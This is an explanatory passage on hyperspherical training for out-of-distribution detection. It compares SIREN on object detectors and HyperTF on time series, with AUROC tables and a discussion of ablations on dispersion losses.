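An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each one. If it was trained on cars and pedestrians but not deer, it should mark a deer on the road as unfamiliar instead of labeling it a pedestrian. *SIREN* (Du, Gozum and colleagues, 2022) trains object detectors to do this with a loss that is based on von Mises-Fisher (vMF) clusters and has no dispersion term.

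For an object of class $y$ with normalised embedding $\mathbf{r}$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{Z_d(\kappa_y)\exp(\kappa_y\boldsymbol\mu_y^\top\mathbf{r})}{\sum_j Z_d(\kappa_j)\exp(\kappa_j\boldsymbol\mu_j^\top\mathbf{r})}.$$

SIREN learns a separate concentration $\kappa_j$ for each class, so a varied class can have a looser cluster than a uniform one. It adds a loss based on these concentrations to the usual losses for labelling objects and placing boxes. If all the concentrations were equal, the added loss would be CIDER's compactness loss.

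The next table shows the AUROC obtained with the KNN score before and after adding SIREN's loss. Deformable DETR is a transformer-based object detector, and Faster R-CNN is an older convolutional one. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes of everyday objects, and BDD100K has ten classes from driving scenes.

| Object detector | Known classes | OOD images | Ordinary training | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | PASCAL VOC | COCO | 62.15% | 78.23% |
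| Deformable DETR | PASCAL VOC | OpenImages | 59.64% | 74.93% |
| Deformable DETR | BDD100K | COCO | 80.90% | 86.56% |
| Deformable DETR | BDD100K | OpenImages | 79.64% | 89.00% |
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | COCO | 87.14% | 89.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | OpenImages | 84.54% | 88.80% |

SIREN improves detection in every row without reducing accuracy on known objects. The gains are largest where the ordinary network was weakest. Du and colleagues don't divide the unfamiliar objects into near-OOD and far-OOD, so the results don't show for which kind detection improved.

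Fixing every concentration at 10, which is equivalent to CIDER's temperature of 0.1, gave an AUROC of 77.67% on the first pair in the table. The compactness loss therefore accounts for 15.5 of the 16.1 points gained on that pair, and learning the concentrations adds about half a point. This is strong evidence for hyperspherical training in general, but it provides little evidence about extra separation because Du and colleagues did not measure the angles between prototypes or try adding a dispersion loss.

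In a test of embedding size, the best result used 16 dimensions, too few for a simplex of 20 classes, which needs 19. With 64 dimensions, where a simplex fits easily, AUROC fell to 76.86%. Room for the widest equal spacing was therefore not enough to improve detection. This is weak evidence about the effect of spacing, because 16 dimensions still allow every pair of prototypes to be at least 90° apart, only 3° short of the simplex, and Du and colleagues found that training became unstable when the dimension was too large.

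### Time series

Lunardi and colleagues apply hyperspherical training to time series such as heart recordings, sounds and movements measured by wearable sensors. Their method, HyperTF, has one encoder for the original signal and another for its frequencies, computed with a Fourier transform. Both encoders produce embeddings on the same sphere and share one learned prototype per class. Training combines a cross-entropy loss on the cosines with a term that pulls the two embeddings of a signal together. The final method has no dispersion loss.

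The time-series experiments use 158 datasets from two public archives, UCR for single-channel signals and UEA for signals with several channels. Each dataset in turn supplies the known classes, and the others supply the OOD inputs. Near-OOD inputs come from another dataset of the same signal type, such as a second set of heart recordings, and far-OOD inputs come from a different type. All methods use the same encoder architecture and embedding size. The far-OOD figures below are simple averages over the six groups of signal types that the paper reports.

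| Method | UCR near | UCR far | UEA near | UEA far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with Mahalanobis | 91.9% | 91.5% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| KNN+ | 93.1% | 96.2% | 91.6% | 88.7% |
| SSD+ | 93.8% | 96.6% | 93.4% | 95.6% |
| CIDER | 92.8% | 95.7% | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| HyperTF | 93.9% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.3% |

HyperTF has the highest AUROC in each column, although its lead over SSD+ on UCR near-OOD inputs is only 0.1 points. CIDER, the only method in the table with a dispersion loss, trails SSD+ in all four columns. CenterLoss harmed detection in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, but here it does slightly better than the Mahalanobis score on an ordinary network, with near-OOD AUROCs of 92.7% on UCR and 89.2% on UEA.

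These near-OOD tests may be easier than the image ones, because a new dataset can differ from the training data in its sensors and processing as well as its classes. Lunardi and colleagues also stretch or shorten OOD signals to match the length of the known ones, and copy or drop channels so that the channel counts match. The altered signals could contain artefacts that make them easy to detect, like the resized images in older benchmarks.

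The ablation on UEA does test separation. Lunardi and colleagues started from an ordinary network that used only the original signal and changed one part at a time. The table gives AUROC for the KNN and Mahalanobis++ scores.

| Version | Near, KNN | Near, Mahalanobis++ | Far, KNN | Far, Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 85.80% | 93.49% | 87.97% | 95.33% |
| Hyperspherical cross-entropy | 92.86% | 94.58% | 93.98% | 95.78% |
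| With two altered views and an input projection | 95.69% | 97.63% | 95.60% | 98.17% |
| With CIDER's dispersion loss tried as an addition | 93.78% | 97.28% | 95.71% | 98.24% |

Moving to the hypersphere raised AUROC with the KNN score by 6 to 7 points on both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. Adding the dispersion loss then lowered near-OOD AUROC by 1.9 points with KNN and 0.4 with Mahalanobis++, and raised far-OOD AUROC by only 0.1 with either score. Lunardi and colleagues don't report variation between runs for these figures, so the smaller differences may be noise.

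The test may also understate what dispersion can do, because HyperTF learns its prototypes by gradient descent, which keeps the dispersion loss from acting directly on the encoder as it can in CIDER. Repeating the ablation with moving-average prototypes would show whether the weaker near-OOD result comes from wider spacing or from the prototypes moving before the embeddings do.
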